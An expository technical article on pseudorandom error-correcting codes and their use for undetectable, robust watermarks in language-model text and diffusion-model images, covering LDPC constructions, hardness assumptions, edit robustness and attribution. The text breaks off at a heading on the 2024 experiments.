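# Pseudorandom error-correcting codes as a basis for undetectable, robust watermarks

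## What is a pseudorandom code, and how is one built?

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generative model places in its output during generation and that a detector with a key can find. A pseudorandom error-correcting code, or pseudorandom code (PRC), supplies such signals. Its codewords are bit strings that look uniformly random to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after many of the bits have changed. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced these codes and used them to watermark text from language models.

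A watermark is robust if the detector still finds it after a stated kind and amount of change to the output, such as random substitutions in a tenth of the positions. It is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell watermarked output from ordinary output, even after many queries. It is distortion-free if a single watermarked response has the same distribution as a single ordinary response. This is weaker than undetectability, because a collection of responses may still reveal the watermark.

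In one scheme that Christ and Gunn discuss, the model generates every response from the same secret string of random bits. Each response, taken alone, is a fair sample. But the first word of every response tends to come from the same few choices, and so does the second, so a user who sends enough prompts will notice. The operator can keep a stock of secret strings and pick one at random each time, but then the detector must compare a text with every string in the stock. If the stock is small enough for an efficient detector to search, an efficient observer can also spot the repetition.

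Whether a watermark needs to be undetectable is debatable. Christ and Gunn grant that some noticeable changes to a model may do no harm, but they insist on undetectability to protect quality. Nobody can measure the quality of text across all its uses, but if no efficient test can distinguish watermarked output from ordinary output, then watermarking cannot have lowered any efficiently computable measure of quality.

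### Why the two aims conflict

Error correction needs redundancy, which means that some bits of a codeword must depend on others in a way that survives when a few bits change. But for the codeword to be undetectable, an outsider must not be able to notice any such dependence.

A simple code built from a pseudorandom function (a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key) makes the conflict measurable. The encoder draws the first $L$ bits at random and computes each later bit by applying the function to the previous $L$ bits. The decoder recomputes each later bit from the $L$ received bits before it and counts the matches. All of these bits match in an intact codeword, compared with about half in an unrelated string.

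One flipped bit breaks its own match and also scrambles the $L$ predictions that depend on it, so the code tolerates only error rates well below $1/L$. With $L = 128$ and 1% of the bits flipped at random, about 63.5% of the predictions still match. At 10%, the excess over one half is less than one in a million. Shortening the window to 20 bits raises the match rate at 10% noise to about 54.9%, but codewords then start to repeat. After about $2^{L/2}$ samples, here roughly a thousand, an observer has a good chance of seeing two codewords that start with the same 20 bits and are therefore identical. To tolerate a constant error rate at every length, a code of this kind would need a window of constant size, and an observer could then distinguish the code from random bits with a constant number of samples.

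Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025) proved in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* that no PRC can withstand a constant rate of random errors if its security proof treats generic cryptographic tools as black boxes. The result covers random oracles (idealised hash functions) and even an idealised form of program obfuscation. Pseudorandom functions suffice if the tolerated error rate shrinks towards zero as the code grows, so the barrier applies only at a constant error rate, which a useful watermark needs to tolerate. Overcoming it requires a hardness assumption related to codes and noise.

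### The definition, and the step from code to watermark

A secret-key PRC consists of three efficient algorithms: a key generator, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the key and a message into an $n$-bit codeword. The decoder takes the key and any string, and returns either a message or a symbol meaning that it found none. Christ and Gunn require three properties, each of which may fail only with negligible probability, meaning one that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter.

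- Error correction: the decoder recovers the message from a codeword that has passed through a given channel, meaning a rule by which errors enter.
- Soundness: on any fixed string, chosen independently of the key, the decoder returns "nothing here". This bounds the false positive rate, the probability that the detector flags content made independently of the key.
- Pseudorandomness: an efficient algorithm that may request codewords for messages of its choice, as many as it has time for, cannot tell the encoder from a source of fresh random strings.

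A watermark often needs only a zero-bit code, which indicates that it is present but carries no further message. The definition must require soundness because otherwise a decoder that always outputs "present" would satisfy it.

In a public-key PRC, the encoder and decoder use different keys, and codewords must be pseudorandom even to someone who has the encoding key. Anyone can then produce codewords, but only someone with the decoding key can recognise them.

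A generative model is a randomised algorithm, so one can write it as a procedure that takes a prompt and a random seed. To turn a PRC into a watermark, the operator replaces that seed with a fresh codeword for every query. This requires that a uniformly random seed give exactly the model's ordinary output distribution, and that the seed be recoverable from the output, at least approximately. To test a piece of content, the detector estimates its seed and runs the PRC's decoder on the estimate.

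The watermark is undetectable because anyone who could tell watermarked outputs from ordinary ones could use the same test to tell codewords from random strings. It is robust if the decoder can tolerate the combined errors from estimating the seed and from edits to the content. For text, a suitable sampling rule biases each output bit towards the matching bit of the seed, so the text itself serves as the estimate.

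*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) points out that PRCs are necessary as well as sufficient for robust, undetectable watermarks. If a model outputs uniformly random strings, any robust, undetectable watermark for it is itself a PRC, because the watermarked strings look random and a key holder can recognise them even after they are damaged.

### Building the code from sparse parity checks

The construction starts from an assumption called learning parity with noise (LPN). Let $G$ be a random matrix of bits with $n$ rows and $g$ columns, where $g$ is much smaller than $n$. A sample is the sum, modulo 2, of a random selection of the columns, with each bit of the sum then flipped with some constant probability below one half. Under LPN, no efficient algorithm can tell the sample from $n$ random bits. Without the noise, every sample would lie in the small space spanned by the columns of $G$, which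 linear algebra could detect.

Noisy codewords of a random linear code are thus pseudorandom under the LPN assumption, even to an adversary who knows $G$. This means $G$ cannot serve as a decoding key, so a decoder needs some further secret about the code.

Christ and Gunn use sparse parity checks as that secret. A parity check is a set of positions in a codeword whose bits should sum to an even number, and its sparsity $t$ is the number of positions in the set. Codes defined by sparse parity checks are called low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, and engineers have used them for decades to correct transmission errors. The PRC version works as follows, with all sums modulo 2.

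1. Draw $r$ secret checks, each a random set of $t$ positions out of $n$. Write them as the rows of a matrix $P$, with a 1 at each chosen position.
2. Draw a generator matrix $G$ at random among those that satisfy $PG = 0$. Every column of $G$ then passes every check, and so does every sum of columns.
3. Draw a random string $z$ of $n$ bits, the one-time pad. The decoding key is $(P, z)$ and the encoding key is $(G, z)$.
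4. To encode, draw a random vector $s$ of $g$ bits and a noise vector $e$, each of whose bits is 1 with a fixed probability $\eta$. Output $Gs + e + z$.
5. To test a string $x$, add $z$ to it and count how many of the $r$ checks fail. Report a codeword if the count falls clearly below $r/2$.

The pad $z$ ensures that any fixed string $x$ fails about half the checks, because $P(x+z)$ is uniformly random when the rows of $P$ are linearly independent, as they are with overwhelming probability. Without the pad, the all-zero string would pass every check under every key, which violates soundness. The pad also makes the codeword independent of $P$, so an editor who lacks the keys cannot target the positions where changes would do the most damage.

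This code is harder to decode than the usual LDPC code. Engineers normally keep $t$ constant and recover the message with an algorithm called belief propagation, but here $t$ grows with $n$, and belief propagation stops working at noise rates beyond about $(\log t)/t$. Counting failed checks works at much higher noise rates, but it only detects whether a string is a noisy codeword. Christ and Gunn therefore send a message one bit per block, using a codeword for each 1 and a random string for each 0. For long messages, they send only a short random seed this way and use it to mask the output of an ordinary error-correcting code.

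### How many positions should a check have?

Suppose that each bit of a codeword has been flipped with probability $p$. A check still holds if an even number of its $t$ positions flipped, which happens with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-2p)^t}{2}.$$

(The technical overview in Christ and Gunn's paper has a minus sign here, but their later proof has the plus.) The checks are at random positions, so almost the same formula applies when an editor's changes are bunched together. The rate $p$ has to include the encoder's noise. If the encoder flips 5% of the bits and an editor then flips 10%, the combined rate is 14%.

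On an unrelated string, each check holds with probability 1/2. With 16,384 checks, the fraction that hold has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{16384}$, or about 0.4 percentage points.

| Noise rate | Sparsity $t$ | Checks that hold | Excess over 50% | Excess ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 75.6% | 25.6 points | 66 |
| 10% | 7 | 60.5% | 10.5 points | 27 |
| 30% | 3 | 53.2% | 3.2 points | 8 |
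| 30% | 7 | 50.1% | 0.08 points | 0.2 |

At 10% noise, checks of three positions and checks of seven both give a clear signal. At 30%, the signal from checks of three is still detectable, but the signal from checks of seven is indistinguishable from sampling error. More checks would make it detectable, but at 30% noise each extra position in a check multiplies the number of checks needed by $1/0.4^2$, a little over six. Raising the $t = 7$ signal to five standard errors would take about 9.3 million checks and a codeword at least that long.

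Detection also depends on the decoder's threshold. In the proof, the decoder reports a codeword only if the fraction of failed checks is below $1/2 - r^{-1/4}$. With 16,384 checks, that fraction must be more than 8.8 percentage points below one half, which happens for an unrelated string with probability below $e^{-256}$. Such a detector would miss the 3.2-point signal in the table, even though that signal is eight standard errors from chance. The threshold suits a theorem about very long codes, but a practical detector can require a smaller gap.

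All of this favours small $t$, but a small $t$ also makes it easier for an outsider to find the checks. Someone who collects many codewords can search every set of $t$ positions for one whose parity is unbalanced across the collection. The pad may turn "usually even" into "usually odd", but the imbalance remains. A codeword of 16,384 bits has about $7 \times 10^{11}$ sets of three positions, which ordinary computers can search, but about $6 \times 10^{25}$ sets of seven.

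For a fixed $t$, the search takes about $n^t$ steps, which is polynomial in $n$, so $t$ must grow with $n$ for the code to be pseudorandom in the formal sense. It cannot grow faster than $\log n$, because the signal $(1-2p)^t$ must stay above a sampling error that shrinks only as a power of $n$. Christ and Gunn therefore set $t$ to a constant times $\log n$, with a smaller constant the more noise the code must survive. They prove that this code is robust to every channel that changes at most a fraction $p$ of the bits, for any constant $p$ below one half.

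The compromise permanently exposes the code to a quasi-polynomial attack. With $t$ proportional to $\log n$, exhaustive search takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the sparsity that makes decoding possible also makes this search possible, and proposes a different construction to avoid it. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes three attacks on the LDPC version.

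### Two routes to pseudorandomness

LPN concerns a uniformly random $G$, but the $G$ in this code has sparse checks planted in it, so the security proof must show that it is indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. Christ and Gunn give two arguments for this, each with its own set of assumptions, and their theorem holds if either set is true.

The first hides the planted checks by making $G$ narrow. A uniformly random $G$ with $g$ columns passes any given check with probability $2^{-g}$, so if the number of possible sparse checks far exceeds $2^g$, a random matrix passes many of them by chance. For $n = 16{,}384$ and $t = 7$, there are about $2^{86}$ possible checks, and a random matrix with 60 columns would pass about 50 million. Christ and Gunn prove that for $t$ proportional to $\log n$, and $g$ a suitable constant times $\log^2 n$, the planted matrix is statistically almost identical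 to a random one, so even unlimited computing power could not reliably tell them apart. This holds for up to $0.99n$ planted checks.

The drawback is that the secret $s$ is short. A determined attacker could try every value of a sixty-bit secret, and although the length $g$ of $s$ grows with $n$, it grows slowly. An attacker whose running time is polynomial in $n$ can run for time $2^{O(\sqrt{g})}$. The proof therefore relies on LPN resisting attacks with that running time, which is a subexponential form of the assumption. The usual form only requires resistance to polynomial-time attacks.

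The known algorithms are consistent with this. Cryptographers have relied on LPN since the early 1990s. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), the breakthrough against it was a 2003 algorithm that needs $2^{O(g/\log g)}$ time and samples, and a 2005 refinement needs far fewer samples but more time. For a secret of $g = 10{,}000$ bits, ignoring constants, the exponent $g/\log g$ is about 750, compared with 100 for $\sqrt{g}$.

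The second route uses a wider $G$, with $n^\varepsilon$ columns for some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so that the usual polynomial-time form of LPN is enough. A random matrix of that width would have no checks this sparse, so the planted checks distinguish $G$ from a random matrix, and the proof must assume that they are hard to find. Under this assumption, called the planted XOR assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell a uniformly random $n \times m$ matrix from one that is random except for a single hidden check of sparsity $t$.

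Christ and Gunn extend an assumption about one hidden check to a code with many by adding the checks one at a time. If an algorithm can distinguish a matrix with no planted checks from a matrix with $r$ of them, then for some $i$ it can distinguish $i$ checks from $i+1$ with at least $1/r$ of its original advantage. It can then be used to solve the single-check problem, because planting $i$ more checks in a matrix that has either none or one produces a matrix with either $i$ or $i+1$. Each added check can use up a dimension, so the original matrix needs $m + r$ columns to end up with $m$.

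How plausible planted XOR is depends heavily on the width $m$. When $m$ is below about $t \log n$, the assumption is a theorem, by the same counting as in the first route. When $m$ is within a multiple of $\log n$ of $n$, the assumption is false, because only polynomially many candidate checks remain and an attacker can test them all. The first version of Christ and Gunn's paper set $m$ proportional to $n$, only to simplify the notation. An anonymous CRYPTO 2024 reviewer pointed out that the assumption is also false at that width, by a theorem in the updated version of a paper they had already cited. In the corrected version, $G$ has $n^\varepsilon$ columns and there are $n^\varepsilon$ checks, so the proof uses planted XOR at width $2n^\varepsilon$, which avoids the attack. The first route needed no correction because it doesn't use planted XOR.

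The episode is some reason to prefer the first route. Christ and Gunn themselves describe planted XOR as less well known than LPN and not a standard cryptographic assumption, and whether it holds turned out to depend on a parameter that had seemed to be a matter of convenience.

### Results from 2026

Several results from 2026 bear on these assumptions, but none undermines either at the strength the codes need. One is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the satisfiability problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later with a proof formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. The hypothesis concerns the hardest instances of 3-SAT, whereas LPN concerns random instances of a different problem. Cryptographers had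 also known since 2003 that LPN takes less than fully exponential time, and only an attack near $2^{O(\sqrt{g})}$ would threaten the first route. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it doesn't speed up any practical computation.

*Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* gives the first subexponential algorithm for refutation, the task of certifying that a random system of noisy equations has no good solution. Refuting is at least as hard as telling noisy codewords from random strings, for which subexponential algorithms already existed. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) identifies easy cases of noisy $k$-XOR, which differs from planted XOR. Each equation in noisy $k$-XOR involves only $k$ unknowns, whereas the visible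 matrix in planted XOR is dense and only the hidden relation is sparse. The same paper still describes LPN as conjecturally subexponentially hard, even for an attacker with subexponentially many samples.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattice-based encryption, one of which describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack two current standards. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the discovery poses no immediate threat to existing cryptography. The two standards rest on lattice problems, not on LPN or planted XOR.

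## How is text watermarked, and which edits does the watermark survive?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one. Christ and Gunn use a codeword as a source of randomness for that draw. Their rule is simplest for a model whose only tokens are 0 and 1.

### The sampling rule

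Let $p$ be the model's probability that the next bit is 1, given the text so far, and let $x$ be the next bit of the codeword.

- If $p \le 1/2$, the sampler outputs 1 with probability $2xp$.
- If $p > 1/2$, it outputs 1 with probability $1 - 2(1-x)(1-p)$.

Suppose $x$ is a fair coin flip. In the first case, the output is 0 when $x = 0$ and is 1 with probability $2p$ when $x = 1$, so the overall probability of a 1 is $p$. In the second case, the output is 1 when $x = 1$ and is 1 with probability $2p - 1$ when $x = 0$, so the overall probability is again $p$. A random seed therefore gives exactly the model's ordinary output distribution, as undetectability requires.

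The output also tends to match the codeword. When $p \le 1/2$, the two always agree if $x = 0$ and agree with probability $2p$ if $x = 1$, so they agree with probability $1/2 + p$ overall. The other case is the mirror image, and the general formula is

$$\Pr[\text{output} = x] = \frac{1}{2} + \min(p,\, 1-p).$$

The last column below gives the number of three-position parity checks that would be needed for the signal to reach five standard errors if every bit had the same $p$ and nothing else added noise.

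| Model's probability $p$ | Agreement with codeword | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 25 |
| 0.3 | 80% | about 540 |
| 0.99 | 51% | about 390 billion |

Predictable text therefore carries almost no signal. No rule could avoid this entirely, because if a model has only one possible response to a prompt, that response can't carry a watermark.

Real vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, so Christ and Gunn write each token as a string of bits, chosen so that no token's string is the beginning of another's. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the total probability of the tokens that continue with a 1, divided by the total for all tokens that fit the bits so far. This leaves the distribution of tokens unchanged but spreads each token's entropy (a measure of unpredictability) over many bits. Christ and colleagues estimate that realistic text has about one bit of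 entropy per word. If each token in a vocabulary of 100,000 took 17 bits, most of those bits would be nearly certain.

Converting tokens to bits also makes random bit errors a poor model of editing, because replacing one word changes several neighbouring bits together. Christ and Gunn suggest using only the first bit of each token to avoid this. In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) object that the first bit is reliably unpredictable only if the designer knows roughly how often the model will use each token and the model's output stays close to those frequencies.

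### How much entropy is enough?

The theorems are stated in terms of a passage's empirical entropy, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave it. A hundred fair coin flips have 100 bits of empirical entropy, while a hundred bits that the model predicted correctly, each with 99% confidence, have only about 1.4 bits.

Under either set of assumptions behind the LDPC code, Christ and Gunn prove that the watermark survives random substitutions at any constant rate below one half, provided that the text has enough entropy. If a block of $n$ bits has at least $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n$ bits of entropy, the sampled text disagrees with the codeword in at most a $1/2 - \varepsilon$ fraction of positions, except with negligible probability. If an editor then flips each bit with probability $1/2 - \delta$, the disagreement rises to about $1/2 - 2\varepsilon\delta$. This is still a constant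 below one half, so the watermark remains detectable if the code has suitable parameters. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, note that a small change to the proof extends it to substitutions chosen by an adversary.

The watermark also survives cropping. A long response uses a fresh codeword for every block of $n$ bits, and the detector tries every starting point, so a fragment needs only one complete block with enough entropy to be detected. The theorem guarantees such a block if a fragment of $L$ bits has at least $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,L + 2\sqrt{2}\,n$ bits of entropy, where the second term accounts for the incomplete blocks at the two ends. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and text with half a bit of entropy per position, the fragment must be about 28 codewords long to meet this condition, which assumes the worst case, where the incomplete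 blocks hold as much entropy as they can. If the entropy is spread evenly, two codewords' length is enough, because any fragment that long contains a complete block.

### Deletions and the majority code

Earlier undetectable schemes hash the preceding tokens, much like the pseudorandom-function code in the previous section, so the detector needs unbroken runs of watermarked tokens. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which leaves no unbroken runs. Hashing only every second token defeats this regular pattern, but Christ and Gunn know of no fix for these schemes if the model inserts the emojis at random places.

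Deletions are also a problem for parity checks, because one missing bit shifts all the later ones. Repeating each bit many times would help, but a string like 000111000 doesn't look random. Christ and Gunn use a majority code, which replaces each codeword bit with a random block of $T$ bits whose majority equals that bit, where $T$ is odd. Exactly half of all $T$-bit strings have a majority of 1s, so a random codeword bit produces a uniformly random block.

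The decoder cuts the text it receives into $n$ equal pieces and takes the majority bit of each. In a random block of $T$ bits, the majority typically leads by about $\sqrt{T}$ bits. Random deletions are spread fairly evenly, so each piece comes mostly from the right block, and its majority is correct with a constant probability above one half. Wrong majorities act as substitution errors, which the underlying pseudorandom code can tolerate.

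This requires a lot of text. Random deletions shift the pieces by up to about $\sqrt{nT}$ positions. That shift is small compared with $T$ only if $T$ is larger than $n$, and the proof uses a still larger $T$. For a code of 16,384 bits, even $T = n$ gives a codeword of 268 million bits.

With the majority code, the watermark survives random deletions at any constant rate below one, combined with random substitutions at any constant rate below one half. The theorem requires the text to be "variable", meaning that the sampling rule's own errors behave like independent flips at a fixed rate. Roughly, the entropy must be spread evenly and words must not repeat too often. Golowich and Moitra object that decades of linguistics contradict this assumption, since earlier words strongly influence later ones. Mazor and colleagues call a strict version of the condition unrealistic and say that a prompt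 asking for emojis can break it, because predictable emojis carry no entropy and errors collect around them. The theorem may therefore not apply to the text such a prompt produces, although Christ and Gunn present resistance to randomly placed emojis as an advantage of their scheme.

### A flaw in the first version

The definition of a pseudorandom code guarantees error correction only if the errors do not depend on the key. The first version of Christ and Gunn's paper did not account for this in responses several blocks long. The model's probabilities in the second block depend on the text of the first, which depends on the first codeword and hence on the key. The sampling errors in the second block could therefore depend on the key, so the proofs of detection and robustness failed. The proof of undetectability was not affected.

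The corrected scheme adds a separate one-time pad to each block's codeword. The pads ensure that the text of earlier blocks contains no information about the code's key that could influence later errors. The watermarking key must include a pad for every block of the longest permitted response. Because a fragment could have come from any block, the detector tries every pad at every position.

### Errors chosen after seeing other codewords

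A watermark that survives errors chosen without seeing any watermarked text may still fail against someone who collects many watermarked responses before deciding what to change. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* illustrates this with a contrived model that omits the watermark only when its prompt is watermarked. Someone who has never seen a watermarked response cannot exploit this, but anyone else can paste one in as the next prompt and get unwatermarked text without editing anything.

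The same paper proves that a slightly modified LDPC code withstands such adversaries, even if they hold the encoding key. Detection works for any constant fraction of substitutions below one half, and recovery of a one-bit message works for any constant fraction below one quarter. Both limits are the best possible. Changing half the bits can turn a codeword into a random string. Two codewords for different messages typically differ in about half their positions, so an adversary can build a string that differs from each in about a quarter of its positions, and no decoder can determine which codeword it came from.

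An adversary who can also query the detector is more dangerous because each answer shows whether an edit worked. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* converts any one-bit code with the robustness just described into one that tolerates these queries at the same error rate. When built from the LDPC code, the new code tolerates any error rate below one quarter and relies only on the subexponential form of LPN. If the adversary has the encoding key and can query the decoder, the code provably tolerates some smaller constant error rate, and the proof needs a random oracle. All these results cover only substitutions.

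### Insertions and deletions chosen by an adversary

Three constructions handle arbitrary edits, meaning insertions, deletions and substitutions wherever the adversary chooses. They come from Golowich and Moitra, from Christ and colleagues' paper on permuted puzzles, and from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*. In the table, $\alpha$ is the entropy of the text. Golowich and Moitra measure it as a fraction of the maximum for the vocabulary, while Christ and colleagues measure it per token.

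| Construction | Edits tolerated | Alphabet | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golowich and Moitra | a fraction proportional to $\alpha^2$ | grows with the security parameter | local weak pseudorandom functions |
| Christ and colleagues | a fraction of roughly $\alpha^7$ | binary | permuted codes conjecture |
| Huang and colleagues | $n^{1-c}$ edits in $n$ bits, for any constant $c$ between 0 and 1 | binary | same as the LDPC code |

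Golowich and Moitra make the order of the symbols irrelevant. They assign each symbol of a large alphabet to a position in a binary codeword. At least one symbol assigned to a position should appear in the text if the codeword has a 1 there, and none should if it has a 0. One insertion or deletion then changes at most one bit of the recovered codeword, and one substitution changes at most two. They assume that some keyed function looks random on random inputs even though it depends on only about $\log n$ of its input bits, which they consider qualitatively weaker than Christ and Gunn's assumptions.

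The difficulty is that the theorem requires a very large vocabulary, with at least $(8q/\beta)^{2/\beta}$ tokens to embed a code with $q$ symbols, where $\beta$ is at most $\alpha/6$. For $q = 1{,}000$ and text with half the maximum entropy, $\beta$ is at most $1/12$ and the vocabulary would need more than $10^{119}$ tokens. Golowich and Moitra suggest treating groups of consecutive tokens as single "mega-tokens", but leave the reduction to a small alphabet as an open problem.

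Christ and colleagues solved that problem with a different kind of code. They take codewords of a Reed–Solomon code (a standard code built from polynomials), secretly shuffle the positions and relabel the symbols at each position, and then add random noise. The permuted codes conjecture holds that the result looks random. Leaving out any one of the three steps makes the conjecture false in general. The watermark survives edits even by someone who has the detection key and unlimited computing power, but only at a small rate. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that rate is $\alpha^7$, which is below 1% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and one in ten million for $\alpha = 0.1$. The construction also has no public-key version.

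Huang and colleagues construct public-key codes without a new conjecture. They use a known random mapping that steps through a string, copying the current bit and then either staying in place or moving on. If two strings are $k$ edits apart, their outputs differ in only about $k^2$ positions, with constant probability. The encoder runs this mapping backwards on a codeword of an ordinary substitution-tolerant code. No input maps to some codewords, and changing these to ones that can be inverted can flip up to a quarter of their bits, so the underlying code must tolerate slightly more than that. Their binary codes can carry nearly half a bit of message per codeword bit, but the tolerated fraction of edits shrinks as codewords get longer. With $c = 1/2$, for instance, $n^{1-c}$ is 128 edits in 16,384 bits (0.8%) and 1,000 edits in a million bits (0.1%).

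### Text with little entropy

Most of these schemes need more entropy per token when the vocabulary is larger, but the entropy of ordinary prose stays near one bit per word. The scheme by Mazor and colleagues works if a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough passage have one bit of empirical entropy each, regardless of vocabulary size.

They also define random substitution in terms of tokens. The editor decides in advance how to replace each possible token, perhaps with a synonym, and the tokens to replace are then selected at random. Under the subexponential LPN assumption, the watermark survives any constant rate of such substitutions below one half. It also survives random deletions at any constant rate below one if the prompt is "natural", a condition that extends Christ and Gunn's "variable" text to large vocabularies. A code that tolerated high rates of both chosen substitutions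 and random deletions would make this condition unnecessary, but nobody has yet built one with a binary alphabet. Mazor and colleagues rely on the permuted codes conjecture for robustness to a small constant rate of adversarial edits.

If each token of a response is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability, no scheme can tolerate arbitrary changes to more than half of the tokens. An editor who changes up to half of them can reach about half of all possible responses. A detector that still recognised all of these would also flag a random sequence about half the time.

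### Public attribution

Robustness is harmful when a watermark is meant to show who is responsible for a text. Someone could change a few words in a harmless watermarked response to make it offensive, and the detector would still trace it to the model. Christ and Gunn therefore add a second, deliberately fragile test that anyone can run.

Like the original paper's method for hiding secret messages in text (steganography), the attribution scheme uses a code that carries a message. The message in each block after the first is a digital signature of the whole response up to that point. The public test decodes a signature from the text and checks it against the preceding words. It succeeds only if those words match the model's response exactly from the beginning, and it returns the signed portion. An attacker would have to forge the signature to attribute invented words to the model. The operator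 can still run the ordinary robust detector on the same text.

In this construction the public key contains the code's decoding key, so anyone who holds it can also recognise the watermark. The watermark is therefore undetectable only to people without the public key. The robust detector also becomes weaker. Christ and colleagues observe that someone who knows the detection key of earlier codes can remove the watermark with much smaller changes. Their permuted code was the first to withstand that attack.

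### Can a watermark survive any adversary?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can survive every edit that preserves the quality of the text. The formal result, as Christ and colleagues summarise it, assumes an adversary who can turn any response into a uniformly random response of the same quality. The adversary requests a watermarked response and replaces it with one of these random responses. The detector cannot flag most random responses of good quality, because its false positive rate would then be high. The replacement is therefore very unlikely to carry the watermark.

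This does not contradict the robustness theorems, which guarantee detection only if the text has changed by a limited amount, because resampling may replace nearly every word. The conclusion depends on the adversary's ability to resample without losing quality. Golowich and Moitra note that the attack is relatively resource-intensive because it needs a "quality oracle", a way to judge whether each new version is still good. An adversary with enough resources could also train an unwatermarked model and avoid the watermark altogether. They see robust watermarks as aimed at people who edit a text to improve it, or who have little time to disguise it, such as a student who asks a model for an essay just before the deadline.

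## How are images watermarked, and how well does the watermark hold?

In text, most of a codeword is lost because predictable words can't reliably carry its bits. Image diffusion models avoid this problem. They start from a latent, an array of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and remove noise from it step by step, guided by the prompt. A decoder then turns the result into pixels. Each number in the initial latent is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the prompt, so its sign can carry a full bit of a codeword. Detection is harder because the detector has only the image and must estimate the initial latent from it.

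Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, used pseudorandom error-correcting codes to build the first undetectable watermark for image models. It requires no retraining.

### From codeword to picture

1. Draw a fresh codeword $c$ with one entry, $+1$ or $-1$, for each number in the latent.
2. Draw an ordinary Gaussian latent $y$.
3. Keep the magnitudes of $y$ but take the signs from the codeword, so that $z_i = c_i\,|y_i|$.
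4. Run the model on $z$ as usual.

A Gaussian number is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its magnitude, so if the codeword were truly random, $z$ would be an ordinary latent and would produce an ordinary image. The watermark is therefore as undetectable as the code. This undetectability also guarantees that the watermark does not noticeably reduce image quality, even by measures that compare many images. However, Gunn and colleagues warn that their experimental settings do not guarantee secrecy against a determined adversary.

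### From picture back to codeword

To test an image, the detector inverts it: it encodes the pixels and runs the diffusion process backwards, without knowing the prompt, to estimate the latent. The estimate is imperfect. A recovered value near zero could easily have the wrong sign, while a large one probably has the right sign, so the detector weights each sign by its reliability. It models a recovered value $z'$ as the true value plus Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected sign is then

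$$s = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{z'}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2(1+\sigma^2)}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function, which runs from $-1$ to $1$. At the default setting, $\sigma = \sqrt{3/2}$, the sign of a recovered value of 2 is right with probability 85%, and that of a value of 0.1 with probability 52%.

For each parity check, the detector multiplies the expected signs at the check's positions, after allowing for the one-time pad and the encoder's noise. If the product is $\hat{s}$, the estimated probability that the check holds is $(1+\hat{s})/2$. Ignoring the encoder's noise, this probability is 67% for a check on three positions that each have a value of 2. If one of the three values is 0.1 instead, the probability falls to 51%, so the check hardly affects the result. The detector adds the logarithms of these probabilities and reports a watermark if the total exceeds a threshold.

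The operator chooses a false positive rate $F$ when creating the key, and Gunn and colleagues prove that the detector flags any image made independently of the key with probability at most $F$. Because of the one-time pad, each check on such an image is equally likely to come out even or odd, independently of the others. The score is therefore a sum of independent terms, each with two equally likely values. A standard type of inequality bounds the probability that the score exceeds its mean by $\tau$ or more at $e^{-\tau^2/C}$, where

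$$C = \frac{1}{2}\sum \log^2\!\left(\frac{1+\hat{s}}{1-\hat{s}}\right)$$

and the sum runs over all the checks. Setting $\tau = \sqrt{C\ln(1/F)}$ makes this bound equal to $F$.

The detector computes both $C$ and the mean from the image itself, so the theorem holds without assumptions about what photographs look like or how inversion errors behave. Lowering the false positive rate from 1% to one in a million raises $\tau$ by a factor of only $\sqrt{3}$.

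The same codeword can carry a message. When each parity check covers only three positions, belief propagation recovers the message at the error rates a good inversion produces. To limit false positives, the decoder accepts a message only if secret test bits decode correctly (seven bits for a rate of 1%, twenty for one in a million). Decoding is slower than detection and tolerates less damage.

### Schemes that reuse a pattern

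Two earlier schemes also place their signal in the latent. Tree-Ring sets fixed concentric rings in the latent's Fourier transform to zero, and its detector checks for unusually small values there. The latent is therefore no longer Gaussian, and all watermarked images share the same rings.

In its basic form, Gaussian Shading draws every latent from one secret region, which amounts to fixing the signs of the latent's entries. If the region is random, any single image has the right distribution, so the scheme is distortion-free. However, images made with the same key resemble each other. For example, with a prompt about a rose breaking through ice, the flower appeared in the same place every time.

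Drawing a new random number for each image would avoid the repetition, but the detector would then have to search for the right number, as it does with a stock of secret strings for text. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, note that practical deployments therefore often reuse a small pool of numbers, so the repetition returns. A successor, Gaussian Shading++, avoids the search by encoding the number in a pseudorandom codeword that fills half the latent.

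### The 2024 experiments

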